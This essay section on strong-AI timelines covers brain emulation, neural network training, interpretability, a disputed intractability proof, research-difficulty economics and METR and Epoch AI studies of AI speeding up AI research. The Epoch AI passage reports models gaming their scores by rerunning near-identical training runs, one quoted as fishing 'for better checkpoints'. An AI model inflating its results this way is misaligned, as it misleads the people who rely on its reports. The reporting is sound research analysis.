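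Research on the worm has shown that a wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Recordings of neural activity can supply some of the missing information for zebrafish, whose larvae are transparent. Schons thinks robust recordings of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Emulating a mammal will therefore probably depend on inferring neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can do reliably yet.

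Surprisingly crude brain models work to some extent. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled a fly's brain by giving every neuron identical properties and setting the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in it. The model still reproduced part of the fly's response to sugar. In March 2026 the startup Eon announced that it had connected such a model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which seems very optimistic. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon's map didn't include the neurons that drive the muscles, so the team linked brain signals to ready-made patterns of movement. The model also can't form long-term memories.

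The finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, provided better data. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that in most of the demonstrations whose code was available, the fly's brain wasn't really turning what it saw into movement. In some, a flexible program trained on top of the map did this instead. Januszewski and Jain, who helped to make the map, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach".

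Computing power is a smaller problem than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of activity took roughly ten hours. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only 600 connections on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Schons now finds it plausible that the first emulation of a human brain will run within the next few decades. Even if it takes a century, emulation is a serious problem for step 1, because people could work on its known obstacles (cost, measurement and missing detail) even if they could never understand why the brain is intelligent.

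### Training a network

Researchers have got much further with training, which doesn't involve a brain. A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. A training program repeatedly gives the network an example, measures how wrong its answer is, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with a single weight *w* shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, and the training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. If the error is the square of the difference, the program updates the weight like this:

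new *w* = *w* − *r* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

Here *r* sets the size of the steps. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2 when it should output 6, and the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With *r* at 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8. The next two updates take it to 2.28 and 2.57, and further updates bring it closer to 3, so the programmer doesn't need to know that the rule is "multiply by three".

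Large language models learn in much the same way, but with up to trillions of weights. They predict the next word in a text, and a method called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight at once. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data, the measure of error and the step size. They don't write instructions for summarising a contract or finding a bug, and in most cases they couldn't.

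AI researchers understand the training procedure but little of what it produces. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares trained networks to plants, which people grow, rather than bridges, which people construct. As a precedent, it cites steam engines, which engineers ran long before anyone knew the physics behind them. Thermodynamics came from the attempt to explain machines that already worked.

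### Building faster than understanding

Researchers have found it very hard to explain how trained networks work, even though these should be far easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every weight exactly, record every artificial neuron at every moment and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers began to match concepts to combinations of neurons. Within two years the excitement had faded. Different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and a combination that supposedly stood for "God" might also respond to text with no logical connection to God.

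Two of the leading companies have since changed the focus of their interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic followed in December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly been trying to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking the networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

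Lindsey attributes this mostly to urgent needs, such as investigating cases where models misbehaved and monitoring models that do more of their thinking without writing it down, and doesn't present it as proof that full understanding is impossible. But those needs exist only because Anthropic can build models much faster than it can explain them. One of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without any written reasoning, and nobody had to work out how this reasoning works before training a model to do it.

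Some researchers expect explanations of neural networks to catch up with the networks themselves. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, and that earlier networks looked hopelessly tangled because of ordinary design flaws. If so, that would be very good for safety, but it would not support step 1, because the understanding would still have come after the machine was built.

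A defender of step 1 can fairly reply that none of these machines is strong AI. Training might produce impressive systems but stop short of human ability, in which case people would need a theory of intelligence to reach it.

### The proof that learning is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have proved that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases. For example, a method that takes 2^*n* steps needs more steps at *n* = 300 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

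They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw examples of situations paired with what people did in them, and has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

chance of appropriate behaviour ≥ (appropriate behaviours / possible behaviours) + ε

If 3 of 100 possible behaviours would be appropriate, random choice succeeds 3% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε. This margin can shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too fast. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

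The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives data consisting of strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The puzzle is to decide which. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. (This rests on a conjecture about hard problems that nearly all computer scientists accept.)
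2. A practical method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Run it on the puzzle's data, and check whether the program it finds beats a coin flip.
3. So there is no practical method for Dr Ingenia's task, and nobody can create human-like AI by learning from human data.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" that seem like human minds but are nothing like them.

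In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts the first premise and rejects the second. The data in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but Dr Ingenia's data record human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and the scenes they look at have regular shapes and textures. A method could therefore learn very well from such data without being able to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

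The second premise would be true if Dr Ingenia's method had to work on every possible pattern. But then the theorem would show that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, and it would no longer be about human cognition. The output of a cryptographic hash function, a formula designed to scramble its input beyond recovery, is probably one such pattern.

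Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers can do. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the data being about people, so the same reasoning would imply that learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection that networks learned to classify in 2012, is intractable. So would be learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical machine learning always relies on such assumptions. A network's layout makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and engineers choose layouts that suit their data.

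One way to repair the proof would be to argue that human behaviour includes some unlearnable patterns, since people can carry out almost any calculation by following instructions. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that learning is much easier for a network that is given the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, learning is impossible, but people couldn't do the task without the key either. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that behaviour fitting that description is hard to learn, and nobody has either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, so it remains possible that some important part of human thought is too hard to learn from data.

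### How much doubt remains

The theorem concerns how quickly the difficulty grows, so no list of successes could strictly contradict it. But trained models perform far better than it would lead us to expect, which is also the weakness of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Dr Ingenia's task requires only slightly better than chance performance, whereas models can already complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, and one has solved a major open problem in mathematics. Calling these models decoys doesn't affect a forecast, and neither does Searle's Chinese room argument, because a decoy that could do all the intellectual work people do would be strong AI.

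Today's models still fall short on work that calls for judgement. It is uncertain whether more training will fix this, but progress so far hasn't required a theory of the brain, and there is no sign that further progress will.

The cognitive-limits argument leads to "never" only if people can't understand the brain and every other route fails too. The previous estimate for the first condition was 5%. In a world where that is true, intelligence is probably messier than it now appears, so the other routes deserve more doubt than they otherwise would. Suppose that in such a world there is a 30% chance that no kind of training or automated search ever produces strong AI, and that if they all fail, there is a 60% chance that emulation fails as well. The probability of never from cognitive limits is then:

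5% × 30% × 60% = 0.9%

About 1% is therefore a reasonable estimate. Someone much more pessimistic might multiply 15%, 50% and 80% to get 6%, while an optimist might multiply 1%, 10% and 50% to get 0.05%. Most of that range comes from judgements that nobody can test yet, but even 6% is far too small to be the main factor in a timeline.

Limits on understanding are more likely to delay strong AI than to prevent it. If training stalls, strong AI will have to wait for neuroscience or emulation, and people probably won't understand the brain well enough by 2050. Strong AI might then arrive late this century or in the next. A forecaster who gives training a 20% chance of stalling for decades should worry much more about that delay than about the 1% chance that the limits of human cognition prevent strong AI permanently.

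## Estimating how far rising research difficulty slows progress

Discoveries in a field usually get harder to make as the easy ones run out, so human limits could greatly delay strong AI without preventing it. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is one version of this idea. Economists have a more precise version, with an equation and decades of data that a forecaster can use to estimate the delay.

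### The idea-production equation

Models of economic growth often describe the pace of discovery like this:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level that a technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *R* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *λ* is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. When *β* is zero, past discoveries don't make new ones harder, and the higher *β* is, the more each doubling of *A* slows the next.

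With *λ* at 1 and a constant number of researchers, each doubling takes 2^*β* times as long as the one before. Suppose strong AI is ten doublings away on some measure of AI's ability, and the first doubling takes a year. If *β* is 0, so research doesn't get harder, all ten take ten years. If *β* is 0.2, each takes 15% longer than the last, and the ten take 20 years. If *β* is 1, each takes twice as long as the last, and the ten take 1,023 years.

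Hiring more researchers recovers much of the lost time. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, they finish the 20 years of work in about 11 years, and the 1,023 years of work in just under 50. In the long run, the rate of progress settles at *λ* times the growth rate of the workforce, divided by *β*.

This is why rising research difficulty is hard to see in recent AI trends. METR's time horizons have kept doubling every few months while AI companies hired more researchers and bought far more chips for experiments, so the trend already includes the effect of any rise in difficulty. Extending the trend assumes that these inputs will keep growing about as fast as before. If their growth fell from 70% a year to 7%, progress would eventually slow to a tenth of its former pace, even though nothing about the research itself had changed.

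### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and defined research productivity as the growth rate per unit of effort.

| | Research effort | Research productivity | Implied *β* (if *λ* is 1) |
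|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, since the early 1970s | up 18-fold | down about 7% a year | 0.2 |
| The whole US economy, since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down about 5% a year | 3 |

Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and new drugs. For the economy as a whole, they calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the growth rate constant.

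Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet *β* is fifteen times lower for chips because it measures the fall per doubling rather than per year. The number of transistors doubled about twenty times, while the economy's productivity grew by less than 2% a year. Each doubling of transistors raised the research effort needed for the next by only 15%, whereas each doubling of the economy's productivity would raise it about eightfold.

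So much depends on which of these fields AI research resembles. Its rapid doublings suggest that it is like chip research, since a field with a high *β* could hardly have progressed so fast for so long. But nobody has a good estimate of *β* for AI research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about how much AI researchers could speed up progress rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

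One objection to Bloom and colleagues is that they set too high a standard. A researcher who adds as many transistors to a chip as a predecessor did in 1971 has done the same amount of work, but counts as far less productive because the addition is now a tiny percentage of the total. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether scientists have become worse at their jobs, but it matters little for AI forecasting, because forecasters also extrapolate in doublings.

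A more serious problem is crowding, which could explain part of the decline. If *λ* is well below 1, research productivity falls partly because too many people are chasing the same ideas, and *β* is lower than the table implies. The lower *β* would be less encouraging than it sounds, because adding millions of AI researchers would also help less.

### Longer training and larger teams

Ideas could also get harder to find because people have more to learn before they can contribute, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found that each decade, the age at which American inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the size of their teams grew by about 17%. Inventors were also becoming more specialised.

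In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. The age at which they began producing major ideas rose from around 23 at the start of the twentieth century to around 31 at its end. Those who started later didn't make up for it by being more productive in later life. Someone who works until 60 therefore loses eight of 37 productive years, or about a fifth of a career.

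The burden of learning existing knowledge is probably light in machine learning at present, because the field is young enough that graduate students still make important discoveries. It would be heavier if progress from training models stalled and strong AI had to wait for advances in neuroscience. It is also the part of the slowdown that AI could most easily remove. A person needs decades to learn a field and can't copy that knowledge to someone else, whereas a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. But the remaining ideas would still be harder to find, because people have already used the easy ones.

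### A shrinking population

If the number of researchers falls, the equation has a much bleaker consequence. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, worked it out in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). When the population shrinks at a constant rate, the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite. At 1% a year, for example, it is only 100 times this year's amount. Progress slows and eventually stops at:

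final *A* / present *A* = (1 + *β* × *g* / *s*)^(1/*β*)

Here *g* is the present growth rate, *s* is the rate at which the population shrinks, and *λ* is again 1. With *β* at 3 and both rates at 1%, technology never gets more than 59% beyond its present level. In a field like chip design, with *β* at 0.2 and growth of 35% a year, the level rises about 33,000-fold, or fifteen doublings, before it stops.

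The economist Robin Hanson has argued on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that falling fertility could pause innovation for generations. People have less reason to invent things in a shrinking economy, and Hanson expects the economy to keep shrinking until small groups with high fertility, such as the Amish, have grown large enough to replace everyone else. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would pass 800 million in 220 years. They leave school at about 14, so they would have to change a lot before they resumed work on AI, and those changes might lower their fertility.

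Hanson's pause would start late, if at all. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s. The great inventors Benjamin Jones studied began to produce major ideas at 31. A child born in 2026 won't reach that age until 2057, so births from now on can hardly affect the number of researchers before then.

The number of researchers could also keep rising long after the population peaks. Only about one person in a thousand worldwide does research, compared with eight or nine in South Korea, which has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. If every country caught up with South Korea, the gain would offset about two centuries of population decline at 1% a year.

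Even under less optimistic assumptions, population decline affects only very late arrival dates. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year until 2060 and then either stays constant or shrinks by 1% a year.

| Work left, in years of research at the 2026 level | Arrival if numbers stay constant after 2060 | Arrival if numbers shrink after 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | late 2060s | late 2060s |
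| 300 | around 2120 | around 2150 |
| 500 | around 2170 | never |

Someone whose median is 2035 or 2050 can therefore ignore fertility when estimating the median. It only shifts some probability from strong AI arriving after 2150 to it never arriving. Charles Jones also points out that AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going with fewer people.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already doing this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to expect strong AI sooner. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with access to test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or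 recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.)

METR combined the scores into an index of Anthropic's progress and found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't easily explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones worked.

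Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and the public evidence has other explanations. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up.

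These are good objections to the 1.9 figure, but they don't address the redacted evidence, which METR says made it take the finding more seriously. Anthropic has since stated in a stock market filing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The evidence best supports a real acceleration, probably by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. This applies to tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much.

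Staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. People tend to overrate their tools, but even an accurate 12 would be compatible with METR's finding. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding can't speed up research beyond the limit set by everything else that researchers do (others at METR disagree with his assumptions). Suppose that AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The overall speed-up is then:

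1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

Making the first half instantaneous would raise this only to 2. It could go much higher only if AI also took over the other half, which includes deciding what to try.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Epoch AI tested that ability directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had access to the internet. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to come up with ideas, run experiments and improve on the results.

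GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure is 35% without an adjustment for its method making training much slower. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Someone would have to check every result before using it, which would use up some of the time AI saves.

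The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but stopped after several failed experiments.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases from a similar study. In each, agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

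Epoch AI's comparison is harsher on the AI models than it looks, though. People published the training method because it worked, and most human researchers given one attempt and the same budget would probably not have found anything as good. A fairer comparison would include the human researchers' failed attempts. The test also covers only one method, and AI companies had released better models by the time the results came out.

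### How much of the brake AI removes

METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible, because METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, not replacing them. The people supply most of the ideas, and the AI tests them quickly. In the equation, this has the same effect as hiring more researchers and doesn't change *β*.

A single speed-up of this kind offsets rising research difficulty for a limited time, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to prevent a slowdown. If research productivity falls by 5% a year, as it does across the whole US economy, a speed-up of 1.7 makes up for about ten years of rising difficulty. On Ord's reading, AI's share of the speed-up would be about 1.3, which makes up for about five years.

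AI's share of AI research work is currently growing. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports figures from a company executive showing that Claude led about none of the work of building a new model at the start of 2026, 3% by March and 26% by August. People still supervise that work, and the last tasks AI takes over will presumably be the hardest.

There are early signs that AI is beginning to contribute ideas as well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises what OpenAI's researchers said about two recent models. Researchers on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one credited the company's coding agent with key insights,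 and another said their own idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

If AI eventually did all the research, the number of effective researchers would rise with *A* itself. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Progress then speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. With *λ* at 0.5, each doubling makes progress 23% faster if *β* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, each doubling makes progress 29% slower, even though research no longer has to wait for humans. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower *λ*, because extra AI researchers would have to share them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view changed several times during the study.

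Rising research difficulty shouldn't change forecasts for the years before about 2035, because recent trends already include it. AI's help with research also makes those trends more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. Rising difficulty matters if AI remains an assistant and companies can no longer increase their spending quickly. Progress could then fall to a fraction of its present pace for decades, so a forecaster who gives strong AI a 30% chance of not arriving by 2050 should spread much of that 30% into the next century.

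## Combining the parts into one probability distribution

A combined forecast has to track whether a collapse or strong AI comes first, and what happens afterwards. A collapse in 2060 doesn't affect the forecast if strong AI arrives in 2040, and a collapse in 2035 may only delay strong AI. Subtracting the chance of a collapse from the chance of strong AI would wrongly treat both collapses as preventing it.

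### Strong AI or collapse first

In the simplest case, both events have constant yearly rates. Let *h* be the hazard rate for collapse and *r* the corresponding rate for strong AI. If the median wait for strong AI is *m* years, then *r* = ln 2 / *m*. Something ends the wait at a combined rate of *h* + *r*, and collapse accounts for *h* of that, so:

chance that collapse comes first = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

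The table uses the central estimate for the hazard of collapse, 0.05% a year, and the top of the range, 0.2%.

| Median wait for strong AI | *r* | Collapse first, at 0.05% a year | Collapse first, at 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (2030) | 17.3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 24 years (2050) | 2.9% | 1.7% | 6% |
| 100 years (2126) | 0.7% | 7% | 22% |

The sooner strong AI is likely to arrive, the less collapse matters to the forecast. With a median arrival date of 2030, misjudging the hazard of collapse by a factor of four changes the resulting probability by less than a percentage point, but with a median of 2126, the same mistake changes it by about 16 points.

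### The full calculation

Real timelines don't have a constant rate, because they usually have a cluster of early probability and a long tail. The general formula works with a timeline of any shape. It needs these quantities:

- *f*(*s*) is the chance that strong AI would arrive in year *s*, counting from now, if civilisation didn't collapse and human limits didn't prevent it.
- *h* is the hazard rate for collapse.
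- *q* is the probability that human limits prevent strong AI permanently.
- *v* is the share of collapses from which people eventually recover.
- *D* is the number of years by which such a collapse delays strong AI.

The chance *P*(*t*) that strong AI has arrived by year *t* is then:

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *q*) × [*N*(*t*) + *v* × *C*(*t* − *D*)]

*N*(*t*) = sum of *f*(*s*) × e^(−*hs*) over every year *s* up to *t*

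*C*(*t*) = sum of *f*(*s*) × (1 − e^(−*hs*)) over every year *s* up to *t*

*N* covers the futures in which strong AI arrives before any collapse. *C* covers those in which it would have arrived by a given year but a collapse came first. If people recover, strong AI arrives *D* years late, so the formula evaluates *C* at *t* − *D*. The formula allows for only one collapse, but a second would hardly change the result unless the first was likely.

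Here is an invented timeline with a median at the end of 2040. To keep the arithmetic short, it groups the years into blocks and treats every arrival in a block as happening near the block's middle.

| Arrival if nothing interrupts | Chance | Typical wait | Chance of a collapse during the wait, at 0.05% a year | Chance of this arrival date and a collapse first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 25% | 2 years | 0.1% | 0.03% |
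| 2031–2040 | 25% | 9 years | 0.4% | 0.11% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 24 years | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 2061–2100 | 18% | 54 years | 2.7% | 0.48% |
| 2101–2200 | 12% | 124 years | 6.0% | 0.72% |

The last column adds up to 1.6%. Nearly half of that comes from arrivals after 2100, although they have only 12% of the probability. The constant-rate formula would have given 1%, because it uses the median wait of 14 years and doesn't account for the long tail. When the hazard is low, multiplying it by the average wait, which is 32 years here, gives a good quick estimate (0.05% × 32 = 1.6%).

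Suppose that 60% of collapses leave enough behind for people to recover with a delay of a century, and that the other 40% send them back to farming. If people never recover from a tenth of that 40% and take 3,000 years to recover from the rest, then *v* is 96%, and *D* is a century for 60% of collapses and 3,000 years for 36%.

By 2100 no recovery from collapse has finished, so the chance of strong AI is 99% × (88% − 0.86%), or 86%. By 2200 century-long recoveries have added about half a percentage point. The pessimistic column below uses a collapse hazard of 0.2% a year instead of 0.05%, and a 6% chance that human limits prevent strong AI instead of 1%.

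| By the end of | If nothing interrupts | Central estimates | Pessimistic estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 2040 | 50% | 49% | 46% |
| 2060 | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| 2100 | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| 2200 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Ever | 100% | 99% | 94% |

Together, the two obstacles delay the median arrival date by about eight months under the central estimates and about four years under the pessimistic ones. In both cases, almost all of the probability that strong AI never arrives comes from the limits of human cognition, because people eventually recover from most collapses.

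A deliberate slowdown could easily matter more than collapse. A 30% chance that governments soon impose a pause that delays strong AI by ten years would move the median of this timeline to 2045, so thinking hard about a pause would be more useful than refining the hazard of collapse.

### Converting LEAP's forecast

Published forecasts often need converting before anyone can use them this way. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for LEAP gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050 and their 75% date was 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between those points puts the overall median in the middle of 2057, and a smooth curve through the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% dates puts it about a year earlier. If the experts had given AGI less than a 50% chance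 of arriving before 2100, there would be no overall median before 2100.

The conversion is approximate because 80% and 2050 are the median answers to two separate questions, and different experts may have given them. A hypothetical panel of three experts shows how much this can matter.

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
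| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, twice the median of the panellists' own overall chances. But if the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, the same person gives the median answer to both questions, and multiplying the medians gives exactly the median overall chance. LEAP's experts probably tend to follow this pattern, since anyone impressed by recent progress has a reason to give higher answers to both questions. The organisers could check by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

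The LEAP experts' 80% should already allow for catastrophes, so putting LEAP's figures into the full formula as if they described uninterrupted progress would be a mistake. If the risk of collapse is 0.05% a year, the chance of a collapse by 2100 is only 3.6%, so collapse can account for less than a fifth of the experts' remaining 20%.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster could instead list every step that has to succeed and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, on a large scale for less than $25 an hour. Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

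| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself, such as an AI's warning to slow down | 90% | 95% |
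| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For 2043, the five conditions about avoiding derailment have a combined probability of 38%, and the five technical steps have one of 1.1%. The result is so low mainly because of the technical steps, and removing every derailment would raise it only to 1.1%. The cost step is the least likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. Better software would have to make up the rest.

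They estimated the chances of derailment from historical records and judgement. They counted the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years of American history to slow technology, which suggests a 10% chance of another in twenty years. They assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline. They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each of causing such a delay. Their 30% chance of derailment by war reflects China's threats to Taiwan and the possibility that a rival such as Russia would attack if the United States built AGI.

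By these estimates, war, pandemics and depression together have a 40% chance of derailing AGI. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is about 2.6% a year, roughly fifty times the central estimate for collapse. The figures are compatible because a derailment includes any event that makes AGI miss the deadline, even by a year. This is also why the chance of avoiding all five derailments rises from 38% for 2043 to 72% for 2100. A war that delays AI by a decade could prevent AGI from arriving by 2043 but not by 2100. The chance of a collapse, however, only grows over a longer period.

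### Whether the steps should be multiplied

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in an online discussion of the paper that many of the steps are not separate events. For example, better algorithms need less computing power, so progress in one can make up for a shortfall in the other. He compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of random quantities is above its average by calculating the chance that every quantity is above its own average. With five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below average, that gives 1 in 32, when the true chance can be one half. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the result is still the chance that every step succeeds, which AGI doesn't require.

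Christiano also thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted some evidence more than once. They cited the slow progress of self-driving cars when discussing both missing algorithms and slow learning. But either missing algorithms or computers too weak for the task would be enough to explain the slow progress, which would then be little evidence of a separate difficulty with learning.

He made a similar point about derailments, arguing that a war would lengthen the timeline and so should be added as a delay, not multiplied as one more condition. In the invented timeline above, strong AI has a 52% chance of arriving before 2043. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an early war over Taiwan. If the war delays strong AI by two years, the overall chance falls to 51%, and if it delays it by nine years, to 46%. Multiplying 52% by the 70% chance of no war would give 36%, which is right only if a war is certain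 to delay arrival until 2043 or later.

Sanders replied that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay AGI beyond 2043, and that the estimates already allowed for this. He and Allyn-Feuer expected AGI to arrive near the end of the period if it arrived by then at all, which would leave little room for delay. That is a fair defence of 70% for someone who shares their technical estimates, but not for anyone with a shorter timeline. In their paper, they advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment risks substantially. The five risks add up to about 4.9% a year, so the chance of avoiding them all would be 78% over five years, compared with 38% by 2043.

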